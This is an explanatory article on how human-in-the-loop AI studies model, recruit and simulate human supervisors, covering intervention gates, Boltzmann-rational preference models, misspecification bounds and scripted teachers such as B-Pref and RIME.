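# How human-in-the-loop AI studies model, recruit and simulate their human supervisors

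## What supervisors do in these studies, and what robustness to their quality means

In human-in-the-loop AI, a person supplies part of what a machine-learning system needs while it trains or works, such as a correction, a label, a verdict on an argument or an instruction. A "supervisor" is that person, or a program or language model that plays the person's part in an experiment. Some supervisors react slowly, some misunderstand the task, and some lose interest after an hour. A method that works only under a patient expert has limited use, so researchers like to show that theirs tolerates worse help. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a way of training robots that "remains robust to suboptimal and diverse interventions". An intervention is a moment when the supervisor takes control and acts in the system's place. The meaning of this robustness claim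 depends on what the supervisor does in the study, and on who or what the supervisor is.

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it observes, such as an arm movement from camera images. A reward is a number that scores what happened, and reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple reward, which is positive for a finished task and zero for anything else. Imitation learning fits the policy to an expert's actions and needs no reward. Its basic form, behavioural cloning, copies a fixed set of demonstrations. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that small errors then compound and carry the system into situations the demonstrations never covered. Success rate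 is the share of test runs in which the policy completes the task. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) computes it over repeated runs of the finished policy on a real robot.

### Five jobs

The most physical job is taking over from a robot. In one task set by Luo and colleagues, a robot arm must insert a RAM card into a motherboard. The card tilts in the gripper if the arm presses slightly too hard and doesn't go in if it presses too lightly. A human operator watches the arm practise and can take over from the policy at any moment with a 3D mouse. The operator steps in often at the start and less as the arm improves. After an hour and a half of training, the policy succeeded in every test run, compared with 29% for an imitation policy trained on the same amount of human data.

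Other supervisors judge the agent's behavior without ever controlling it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors read a sentence or two about a task and then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They picked the better clip, called a tie, or declared the two incomparable. Each answer took three to five seconds, and a task needed hundreds or thousands of answers. A neural network learned from the answers to predict reward, and the policy trained on those predictions.

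In medicine, the supervisor may handle only the cases that a classifier passes on. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) combines a classifier for chest X-rays with a second model, the rejector, which sends each case to the classifier alone, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who also sees the classifier's output. The radiologist then estimates the probability of a given finding, such as an enlarged heart.

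A debate judge decides between two AI systems that argue for opposite answers. In one item from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the judge must decide whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restrained an existing market or dealt with exploratory research. The judge picks one of the two statements and gives a confidence from 0 to 100, reads a debate with three turns per side, and then picks again.

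The last job is directing an assistant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customers of an airline or a shop. One participant was told to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The participant typed requests, the AI agent searched and changed the airline's database, and afterwards the participant judged whether the task had succeeded and rated how the conversation went.

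Supervisors in these jobs act at different points in the experiment. Kelly and colleagues test their driving policy with no human help, so a bad supervisor can lower the score only through what the policy learned earlier. A radiologist, debate judge or customer is still present during scoring, so a worse one can lower the score even if the AI system has not changed.

### When to act, and what to do

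Taking over from a robot calls for two skills: knowing when to grab the controls and knowing what to do with them. Teegavarapu and colleagues write the supervisor as a pair. The gate, g, gives the probability that the supervisor steps in, and the correction policy, π_H, gives the action that follows. If τ is the recent history, x the present situation and π_R the robot's own policy, then human and robot together choose action a with probability

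π(a | τ) = g(τ) · π_H(a | τ) + (1 − g(τ)) · π_R(a | x)

Kelly and colleagues had already called the human supervisor a "gating function", a term from hierarchical reinforcement learning, which builds a policy out of smaller sub-policies. Their gate equals 1 when the driver judges that the car has left a set of safe states, and 0 otherwise. They designed it as an alternative to DAgger, an earlier algorithm in which a weighted coin toss at each time step decides whether the expert's or the learner's action is used. This switching can feel to drivers like a lag in the steering. Drivers who feel a lag steer differently, so a bad gate can spoil corrections that would otherwise be good.

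The supervisor does not always decide when to help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three arrangements: the robot requests help, the human takes control, or an algorithm has an expert label situations the learner has reached. Each trades off coverage, safety and expert effort differently. The machine decides when to involve a human in the X-ray rejector and in the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, which sends out the pairs of clips on which several reward predictors disagree most. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), there is no such decision to make, because the robot's movement continuously blends the human's action with the policy's. A claim that a method tolerates badly timed help is meaningless if the supervisor has no say over timing.

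### The assumed human, the simulated human and the recruited human

"The human" in a paper can be an assumption in the algorithm, a simulated supervisor or a real person, and Christiano and colleagues have all three in one study. Their learning algorithm assumes that the probability of a person preferring a clip grows exponentially with its reward, apart from a 10% chance of a random answer. To produce test data without people, they also wrote a synthetic oracle that always prefers the clip that truly earned more reward. They hired contractors as well, except on two of the simulated robot tasks, where one of the researchers did the labelling for lack of time. The oracle doesn't match the algorithm's assumption, because it never answers at random. Success with the oracle therefore doesn't show whether the assumed formula describes people or whether the method works with them, which are separate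 questions.

Using real people does not guarantee variation among them either. Sun and colleagues had readings from up to ten radiologists, whereas most work on deferral uses simulated readers. Because a different mix of radiologists had read each image, the researchers pooled the readings into one composite expert. Their system reached 97.5% accuracy, against 92.3% for the composite radiologist with AI assistance. That is a good result, but it comes from a single composite supervisor, and how the system would perform with the weakest of the ten radiologists is unknown.

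Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, list expense, time, variability between people and the difficulty of repeating an experiment as reasons to use substitutes for human supervisors. The strength of the cost argument depends heavily on the task. Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 clip comparisons at about five hours of work, or $36 at the American minimum wage, when the computing for the same experiment cost about $25. The argument is stronger for robots. Teegavarapu and colleagues needed 48 separate training runs, each with a person watching, to compare six methods on two simulated tasks with only four participants.

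I think most experimenters would agree that repeatability is the better argument for simulating supervisors. A participant who has supervised one method already knows the task when the next method comes up, whereas a program can start afresh each time. A program also gives experimenters control over the supervisor's behaviour. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) treats this control as the basis of reproducible experiments, and Bignold and colleagues use it to set a simulated adviser's accuracy to a chosen value and observe the effect on the learner.

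Safety is another reason to use simulation, but simulating the world is different from simulating the supervisor. Kelly and colleagues ran some of their driving tests in simulation because testing in a real car would have been too slow or too dangerous, but the expert driver was still human. Simulating the driver as well lets a researcher study a very careless supervisor without asking a person to act carelessly. Simulated supervisors are less realistic, however, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) notes that results with simulated oracles can differ from results with people.

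### Three meanings of robustness

Write P(m, s) for the result, say a success rate, that method m reaches with supervisor s, averaged over repeated runs. The supervisor comes from some population, such as trained robot operators or the radiologists of one hospital. Take any two supervisors from it, one good and one poor, where "good" and "poor" rest on a measurement of the supervisor and not on P itself. Then there are three different claims to make:

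- Absolute robustness: P(m, good) − P(m, poor) is no larger than a stated margin.
- Relative robustness: P(m, good) − P(m, poor) is smaller than the same difference for a rival method.
- Stable ranking: whichever method is better with one supervisor is better with all of them.

Here is an imaginary study with success rates in per cent.

| | Expert | Average | Novice | Fall from expert to novice |
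|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 95 | 85 | 60 | 35 |
| Method B | 80 | 75 | 65 | 15 |

Neither method is absolutely robust at a margin of 10 points, since A loses 35 points and B loses 15. B is relatively robust because it loses less than A. A wins with the expert and the average supervisor, but the ranking reverses with the novice, so it is unstable.

If B instead scored 55 with the novice, it would still fall by less than A (25 points against 35), so it would still be relatively more robust. But A would now score higher with every supervisor. B is more robust than A in both versions, but that is a reason to choose B only in the original. Relative robustness implies only that B's deficit shrinks as supervisors get worse, and the deficit may never reach zero.

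Absolute robustness can be just as uninformative, because a method that ignores its supervisor is automatically robust to the supervisor's quality. Two of the four policies in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* run with the takeover pedal disabled, so bad timing by the operator could not change their scores. A margin is meaningful only alongside the level of performance.

Published tables of this kind exist, mostly with language models as the supervisors. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) supplies a single row, in which one AI assistant stays fixed while four models take turns as its simulated user on the same 90 episodes. The share of episodes completed successfully before the deadline ranged from 28.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the user to 2.2% with the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. That gap of nearly 27 points is larger than any sensible margin. But a single row cannot support a claim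 about ranking, and these figures alone do not establish that Qwen is the worse supervisor, because inferring its quality from the low score would be circular.

*MIMESIS* (2026) compares several methods of training conversational agents. InfoPO had a higher average score than UserRL both with GPT-5.6 as the user (27.70 to 26.85) and with Claude Opus 5 (26.30 to 25.75). But by mean rank across tasks, where lower is better, InfoPO led under GPT-5.6 (3.44 to 3.56) and UserRL led under Claude Opus 5 (2.93 to 3.21). This reversal is weak because both methods scored zero on a persuasion task under Claude Opus 5, and the mean ranks there are consistent with an average that omits the task. If it is also omitted under GPT-5.6, the two methods tie on mean rank. Still, whether a ranking is stable across users can depend on how the scores are combined.

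Teegavarapu and colleagues found a clearer reversal by changing only the rule for when a simulated supervisor intervened. The reinforcement-learning method of Luo and colleagues improved when the supervisor intervened at random moments. It did worse when the supervisor intervened because the robot's latest action was poor, while the imitation method of Kelly and colleagues improved.

### Quality has more than one dimension

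Supervisors differ in several ways, although all three definitions imply a single scale from worse to better. Bignold and colleagues name seven characteristics of human advice, including accuracy, availability, delay, level of knowledge and drift in the adviser's goals. Four headings are enough for most purposes: timing, correction, knowledge and consistency.

Good timing also means limiting interventions. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly giving long interventions that carry the robot all the way to success, because the learner then overestimates how well it is doing and training can become unstable. Even an operator who controls the robot perfectly can cause this problem. Kelly and colleagues say their method does not suit settings where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

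Correction quality is how well the supervisor acts after taking over. Teegavarapu and colleagues measure it by dividing the number of steps to the goal after the human's action by the number after the best available action. A perfect supervisor scores 1, and their participants' interventions averaged 3.16. The definitions need this kind of measure because it describes the supervisor without using the final success rate of the method under test.

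Knowledge matters most when the supervisor is a judge. Carro and colleagues arranged their debates so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, which makes a false answer to the specific question more attractive to them. Consistency is how steadily the same person supervises over time. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that people tend to give less feedback, and less positive feedback, as a session goes on. In the study by Christiano and colleagues, a single contractor who strayed from the usual labelling schedule made one simulated robot's progress irregular.

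Many experiments reduce all this to one noise setting, such as the share of answers that a simulated supervisor gets wrong at random. Random errors are relatively easy to handle. If a supervisor flips one answer in ten by chance, repeated answers to the same question will still be mostly right, and more data will help. But a judge who believes that supersonic airliners never existed can make the same error every time, and more of that judge's answers only make the system more confident in the mistake. Noise in the answers also fails to capture timing. Teegavarapu and colleagues sorted simulated supervisors into four tiers, from policies that often fail at the task to policies that always succeed, but these tiers grade only corrections. They can't represent an operator who knows what to do but reacts two seconds late, or one who reacts quickly but has clumsy hands. Which of those two is the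 better supervisor may well depend on the method.

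## Mathematical models of the supervisor inside the learning method

To infer a reward from a person's choice between two video clips, a learning method needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on what they value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such an assumption a behavioural model, a function that takes a reward and returns the behaviour of a person who has that reward. The learning method inverts the function to look for the reward that best explains the recorded behaviour. When the behaviour is a set of demonstrations, this is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. If supervisors do something that the function leaves out, such as losing interest, the method attributes it to their preferences.

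### The Boltzmann rule

Most methods assume that the supervisor is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better options are exponentially more likely choices. If r(c) is the value of option c, the supervisor picks it from a set of options C with probability

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The constant β measures reliability. At β = 0 the supervisor picks at random, and as β grows the supervisor approaches someone who always picks the best option. With only two options, the probability depends on the gap Δ between their values:

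P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · Δ))

This two-option version is the Bradley-Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes it as the foundation of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of their answers. The general rule also covers other kinds of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, treat an emergency stop as a choice among all the moments when the person could have stopped the robot. The rule doesn't cover when a supervisor decides to take over. That decision needs a separate model, such as one based on the robot's recent progress.

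Suppose option A is worth 1 more than option B and the supervisor's β is 1. The supervisor then picks A 73% of the time. From that rate, a learner that assumes β = 1 correctly infers a gap Δ of 1, while a learner that assumes β = 3 infers a gap of only one third. Both learners fit the data perfectly, so more answers to the same question would never reveal the mistake.

The mistake is often harmless, because dividing every gap by three leaves the order of the options unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, under the Boltzmann model, the learned reward still ranks policies correctly despite any error in a constant β.

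The inferred rewards can be wrong when β varies between questions. If the same supervisor pays more attention to a second question, so that β is 3, and option C is worth 0.5 more than D, the supervisor picks C 82% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both questions correctly infers a gap of 1 between A and B, but infers a gap of 1.5 between C and D. It would therefore wrongly accept B instead of A in order to get C instead of D. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the Bradley-Terry estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data if evaluators' attention varies.

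When the learner has only a few answers, even a constant error in β matters. Suppose A is better than B by 1, but the learner initially thinks it equally likely that B is better by 1. If the supervisor picks B by mistake, the learner becomes 73% confident in the wrong possibility at β = 1 and 95% confident at β = 3. Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and advise preferring a guess that is too low over one that is too high when β is uncertain.

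They also tried measuring β. In their simulations, the learner first received feedback on four rewards that it already knew, five times each, and picked the β that fitted best. The fitted β worked better than the default of β = 1 when the simulated people were very noisy. A study with seven real users gave a similar result for demonstrations, which the researchers had made hard with slippery controls. Fitting β made little difference for comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly.

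### Mistakes with a direction

People reliably pick the worse option on some questions. No positive β can describe this, because the formula always gives the better option more than half the probability. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Linda problem, in which participants read about a politically active philosophy graduate. Most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible.

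Their remedy is a separate β for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and β falls as that probability rises, so comparisons that look biased count for less. Models trained this way preferred the unbiased answer more often. But the "human" preferences were synthetic. The researchers turned test questions into pairs of answers and by default marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The experiment is good evidence that discounting biased labels helps when a language model can spot them, but weaker evidence that it would help with annotators whose biases are less obvious.

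The quantity inside the exponential can also be wrong. Methods for learning from clips usually assume that people compare the total reward in each clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes two clips that both total −2, but one has a regret of 4, meaning that its behaviour is much further from the best available. The usual formula predicts that people choose each clip equally often. A formula based on regret predicts that they favour the clip with the better decisions, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the regret formula described real preferences better.

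Either way, the person is assumed to know the exact value of every option and to err only in the final choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that this poorly describes people with limited knowledge, including anyone still learning the task.

### The short-sighted supervisor

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control over random events. A learner inferred each person's reward using either the correct model of the irrationality or a Boltzmann model at β = 10. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the irrationalities themselves did. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess.

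One of their examples is a small icy grid with holes, a reward at the top and another at the bottom. The short-sighted person plans at most four steps ahead, so only the bottom reward is in range. If the top reward is worth 4 and the bottom 1, the person walks to the bottom. A Boltzmann-rational person would do that only if the bottom reward were worth nearly as much as the top one, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that it is, and becomes more certain with further demonstrations. A learner with the right model of the person would conclude that the bottom reward is worth something and leave the value of the top one open.

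Short-sightedness can make behaviour more informative. In another version of the grid, a rational person heads for the top reward of 4 whether the bottom is worth 0 or 1, so the learner can't tell from the route what the bottom is worth. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the bottom only if it is worth 1. Seven of the eight irrationalities led, at some strength, to better inference than perfect rationality, provided the learner had the correct model.

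The model doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength still beat the Boltzmann learner. Some of the Boltzmann learner's errors may come from its high β rather than its formula. When Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to simulated short-sighted people, the inferred rewards improved, though often not to the level of a correct model. Fitting β did not help when the simulated people were optimistic.

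### How far a small error can spread

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how accurate a human model must be for the inferred reward to be accurate. They measure the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the model matches the person exactly and grows as the model gives lower probability to what the person does.

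Their first theorem shows that, in any task with continuous actions, a person can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every situation and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward. The squared error can exceed half of the largest possible value. In their example, actions range from 0 to 1 and the reward is described by one number, θ, with low θ favouring low actions. The person's θ is near 0, but this person wildly overvalues a range around action 1 that is so narrow that overall behaviour barely changes. If the recorded action happens to be 1, the learner infers a θ near 1. The construction is adversarial because the overvalued range is placed exactly around the recorded action.

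The second theorem limits the damage:

expected (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 / c) · average KL divergence

The average is over the situations the person actually visits. The theorem's two main assumptions are that a single value of θ fits the data best under the true model of the person, and that both the person's real policy and the assumed one are strongly log-concave in θ. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least c. So once an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it cannot become more likely again at higher θ. Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample to this second assumption, a three-by-three grid where going up is the best move for θ between 0 and 4 and again between 6 and 10, but not in between.

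The 73% example satisfies both assumptions if the unknown θ is the gap and lies between −1 and 1. In that case c is about 0.2, and the divergence between a supervisor with β = 1 and a model with β = 3 is about 0.27. The bound therefore allows an error of up to about 1.7, while the actual error is 0.67. Any two gaps in that range differ by at most 2, so the guarantee is correct but rules out very little. A linear bound is useful only when the divergence is small compared with c.

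In three grid tasks, Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted people and people who underestimated the chance of slipping. They also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. The simulated players misjudged the engine or had not finished learning the game. In all of these tests, small divergences went with small reward errors.

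For the human test, ten people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained one policy to imitate their pooled play. They then moved the learner's assumed model step by step from a near-optimal player to this imitation. The reward error shrank along the way, which is encouraging for handling real human errors, such as misjudging gravity. But the last step gives the learner the policy that generated the data, so the test shows how reward error changes as the model becomes more accurate, but not how accurate a practical model would be. Pooling also hides any differences between the ten players.

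Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic. They object that more than one reward usually fits the data, that log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that two sets of reward numbers can be close together yet represent opposite preferences. Using a measure based on how rewards rank policies, they prove that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate (how much a person values later rewards) or in the assumed effects of actions can produce a large error in the inferred reward.

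These results conflict less than they seem to. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and they say that restricting the candidates might avoid some of the failures. Hong and colleagues had to infer only one number in each task. Optimism is therefore easier to justify for a robot inferring which of a few places a person wants to reach than for a large neural network learning a reward from scratch.

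### Options the supervisor never considered

The Boltzmann formula also needs the set C of options that the supervisor chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the shopper noticed only one pack, the formula gives that pack a probability of 1 whatever the shopper values, so the robot should learn nothing from the purchase.

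In simulated grid tasks, some such mismatches did no harm on average. The worst mismatch occurred when the robot's set included the best option but the person's did not, and the person's set also included options missing from the robot's. The person's choice could then be the worst option in the robot's set, which led the robot to infer the opposite of the true reward. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options because this makes the worst case less likely, although it would not have helped in the peanut example.

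### When the simulator and the learner share a formula

The easiest way to simulate a supervisor is to draw answers from the formula the learner assumes. Such a test cannot reveal that the assumption is wrong, because the simulated supervisor always follows it. On the icy grid, a Boltzmann learner would do well with simulated Boltzmann supervisors but fail with a short-sighted person.

Researchers who reconstruct hidden objects from measurements call this an inverse crime. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) defines it as using "the same (or very nearly the same) theoretical ingredients" to produce test data and to interpret them. It is not always a mistake. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on imaging the inside of an object from electrical measurements, recommends a same-model test as a first check that the program works. The next round of simulated data should come from an independent model.

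Lowering β makes a simulated supervisor err more often, but the supervisor still follows the Boltzmann rule that the learning method assumes. A gentle decline in performance as β falls from 10 to 0.5 therefore does not show that the method is robust to poor supervisors. All of those supervisors would still be more likely to pick the better option, would consider every option, and would make errors that average out over repeated answers. B-Pref, a benchmark for preference learning, builds its scripted teachers on the Boltzmann rule but adds departures from it, such as short-sightedness.

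A perfect oracle is an even easier test. The synthetic oracle of Christiano and colleagues always prefers the clip with more reward, which is equivalent to the Boltzmann rule with infinite β. Ghosal and colleagues prove that with such a supervisor, the true reward remains among the best fits whatever β the learner assumes, so the mismatch between the oracle and the learner's assumption does little damage.

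To study a wrong assumption with a simulated supervisor, researchers have to make the supervisor break the learner's formula, as Chan and colleagues do with their irrational people. Chan and colleagues had a good reason to use simulation, because experimenters can't assign a real person an irrationality or look up that person's true reward to check the answer. But researchers can only simulate the departures they have thought of.

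### When a simple model is good enough

The defence of the Boltzmann rule is mostly practical: it has one parameter, handles many kinds of feedback, and remains usable in large problems. Skalse and Abate add that an accurate reward matters less when the goal is only to imitate someone, since a wrong reward may still help reproduce the right behaviour. When the goal is to learn what a person wants, the linear bound can support the defence, but only if the reward has a few parameters that the data can pin down, the log-concavity assumption holds, and somebody has measured how far the model is from real people. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that relying on the bound when log-concavity fails could cause catastrophic errors that nobody notices.

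In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) made that last measurement in a version of Minecraft where an AI assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. They recorded 18 episodes with five people and scored eight models of the player by cross entropy, which is high when a model gives low probability to the actions that people took. A model that approximates Boltzmann rationality scored 12.23, and the best model trained to imitate the recordings scored 1.89. The randomness in people's own play adds equally to both scores, so the Boltzmann-like model's KL divergence is at least the difference between them, about 10. The linear bound is not reassuring when the divergence is that large.

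Predicting single actions accurately was not enough either. After ten minutes of building alone, real people had finished 80% of the house and the Boltzmann-like player 99%. The imitation player had finished 41%, because its small errors accumulated. A third model, which combined imitation with planning, scored 1.98 on prediction and finished 75%.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each player model and tested it with all the others, which avoids the circular test and is a method most studies of this kind could copy. They chose the assistant trained with the combined model for a test with real players, who needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. The players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. We can't tell from the average rating how the assistant did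 with the weakest builders, and the combined model had learned from only five people.

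## Scripted teachers and synthetic experts that supply labels

A program can easily replace a supervisor who only answers questions. If the experimenter knows the true reward of a task, a few lines of code can compare two clips and pick the better one as often as needed. This scripted supervisor follows fixed rules and has access to the right answer, and the researcher chooses how its labels should differ from that answer.

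### The B-Pref script

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wrote a script for preference learning that later work has reused. They thought the perfect oracles of earlier studies unrealistic, but hiring people for every test of a new algorithm would be too slow. Their script receives two clips, each H steps long, and looks up the true reward r of every step. It then goes through four stages:

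1. If neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold δ_skip, the script declines to answer, like a person who sees nothing worth comparing.
2. If the two totals differ by less than δ_equal, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws an answer from the Boltzmann rule.
4. With probability ε, it reverses that answer.

The third stage applies the rule, with its reliability constant β, to a weighted total of each clip's rewards:

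V = Σ γ^(H−t) · r_t

The new parameter, γ, sets how much the earlier steps of a clip count. At γ = 1 they all count equally. At γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two thirds of the weight, as they might for a viewer who mostly remembers the end. The first two stages use plain totals, without γ.

Lee and colleagues define a perfect teacher and five others that each differ from it in one setting, which isolates the effect of each fault.

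| Teacher | Setting changed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | always picks the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | errs mostly when the clips are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | reverses one answer in ten, however obvious |
| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | declines to compare two poor clips |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | calls close pairs ties |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | favours the clip that ends well |

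Tasks pay rewards on different scales, so a fixed threshold would be strict on one task and trivial on another. Lee and colleagues therefore set both thresholds at a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip, so the Skip teacher's standard rises as the robot improves. But they don't adjust β in this way. At β = 1, if a script picks the better of two clips 73% of the time, multiplying every reward in the task by five would raise that to more than 99%. The quality of the "Stoc" teacher therefore varies by task, and it makes little sense to compare the fall from Oracle to Stoc between tasks.

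### Wrong answers and missing answers

Lee and colleagues tried two algorithms on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per condition. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE reuses more old experience, rescoring it each time the learned reward changes, and it did better than PrefPPO in most of the tests. Both algorithms coped well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On Quadruped, a four-legged walker, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, perhaps because a forced choice between two nearly identical clips trains the learner on a difference that hardly exists.

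Stoc follows the formula that both algorithms assume, so a wrong model of the teacher is unlikely to explain their trouble with it. The algorithms probably had too few answers to average out the noise.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later ran PEBBLE with most of the same teachers. On Quadruped, PEBBLE scored about 620 points with the Oracle and 292 with a Mistake teacher at 10% errors. On a task where an arm presses a button, 10% errors lowered its success rate by only 7 percentage points, but at 20% errors the rate dropped to 22%. The Myopic teacher's errors are systematic, but they clearly lowered the score on only one of four tasks, a two-legged walker. Presumably a robot that walks well at the end of a clip has usually walked well throughout, so the short-sighted teacher still gives the right answer. All these figures are averages over five runs that varied a lot.

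### A method built for the Mistake teacher

Cheng and colleagues designed RIME for noisy labels, and its main tests use the Mistake script at error rates of up to 30%. RIME compares each label with the prediction of its own reward model. It sets aside labels to which the model assigns too low a probability, and it reverses those with a probability below one in a thousand. Researchers still use synthetic labels, as Horter and colleagues did in 2026.

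This is sensible when errors are random, because neural networks tend to learn the general pattern in their data before they memorise the exceptions. But if a teacher makes the same mistake every time, RIME could learn the mistake as the pattern and discard the correct answers as noise. Testing with the Mistake script can't show whether this happens.

Averaged over all error rates, RIME reached 86% success at pressing the button, against 50% for PEBBLE. However, Cheng and colleagues gave every method at least twice as many labels once the error rate reached 20%. They also report what happened when the number of labels stayed fixed, with five runs per figure:

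| Task | RIME, 10% errors | RIME, 30% errors | PEBBLE, 10% errors | PEBBLE, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (points) | 909 | 493 | 749 | 230 |
| Quadruped (points) | 484 | 117 | 292 | 125 |
| Button Press (% success) | 99.9 | 38.8 | 93.1 | 17.8 |
| Hammer (% success) | 46.5 | 1.8 | 36.6 | 15.7 |

With a fixed number of labels, RIME falls by less than PEBBLE on Walker and Button Press, but by about twice as much on Quadruped and Hammer, where it ends up behind. The runs varied so much that this is weak evidence that RIME is less robust on those two tasks. With twice the labels, RIME was clearly ahead on Quadruped at 30% errors, by 301 to 165. Much of its advantage there seems to come from making better use of extra labels, which is valuable if an error-prone supervisor is willing to provide them.

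### The same tasks with scripted and human labels

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) directly compared a scripted oracle with people, in this case the researchers themselves. They describe the disagreement between the two as "quite high across all tasks". A lack of expertise can't explain much of this disagreement, because the researchers know robotics well.

In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. In one pair of clips, the script selected the clip where the robot was closer to the goal, but the human chose the other because the robot in the first had flipped over. In a walking task, the script likewise did not account for a robot falling down.

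These disagreements should not be counted as human errors. The written instructions told the labellers to mark down an ant that had fallen or was heading the wrong way, even if it was nearer the goal, and the benchmark's reward has no term for either. The labellers were therefore using different criteria from the script, and arguably better ones. No value of ε can reproduce these disagreements, because they are concentrated in particular kinds of clip instead of occurring at random.

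Kim and colleagues then trained robots on both sets of labels. One baseline scores each moment of a clip separately, and a second also uses earlier moments. Their own method, Preference Transformer, uses earlier moments too and learns which moments matter most. Each row of the table gives average scores over four datasets, with eight runs per dataset, first for the script's labels and then for people's.

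| Tasks | Separate moments | With memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 26.3 → 20.2 | 39.0 → 24.3 | 50.0 → 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 79.6 → 62.4 | 85.6 → 71.0 | 80.1 → 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 77.3 → 72.8 | 73.4 → 68.7 | 77.6 → 74.7 |

Both baselines did worse with human labels than with scripted ones in every row. On walking and hopping, the baseline with memory did best with scripted labels, but Preference Transformer won by 13 points with human labels. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with scripted teachers can mislead, and they call for a new benchmark.

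The baselines' losses on walking and hopping, however, come from Hopper, a one-legged robot. On the two-legged walker, they did about as well with human labels as with scripted ones. The reversal depends on a single Hopper dataset, where scores typically varied by about 30 points or more between runs. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer leads under both teachers. The scores also measure the benchmark's own reward, which is the script's criterion but differs slightly from the one in the labellers' instructions, so human labels may look worse than they are.

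Labelling took ten minutes or less for most datasets and between one and two hours for the slowest. Because the clips came from existing recordings, one set of human answers could serve all three methods and later ones too. This removes the main argument for a scripted teacher, which is repeatability. That argument still holds in the B-Pref setting, where the clips come from the learner's own behaviour and each new run produces new questions for the teacher.

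Cheng and colleagues did try people in that setting on a small scale, asking five students from unrelated subjects to teach Hopper to do backflips. The students were told only the goal. For each student, RIME and PEBBLE trained at the same time, and the researchers shuffled the two sets of questions so that the student couldn't tell which method a question came from. Each method got 100 answers. This is a good design because every student works with both methods and can't favour either. RIME did significantly better, and Hopper learned to do several backflips in a row with it.

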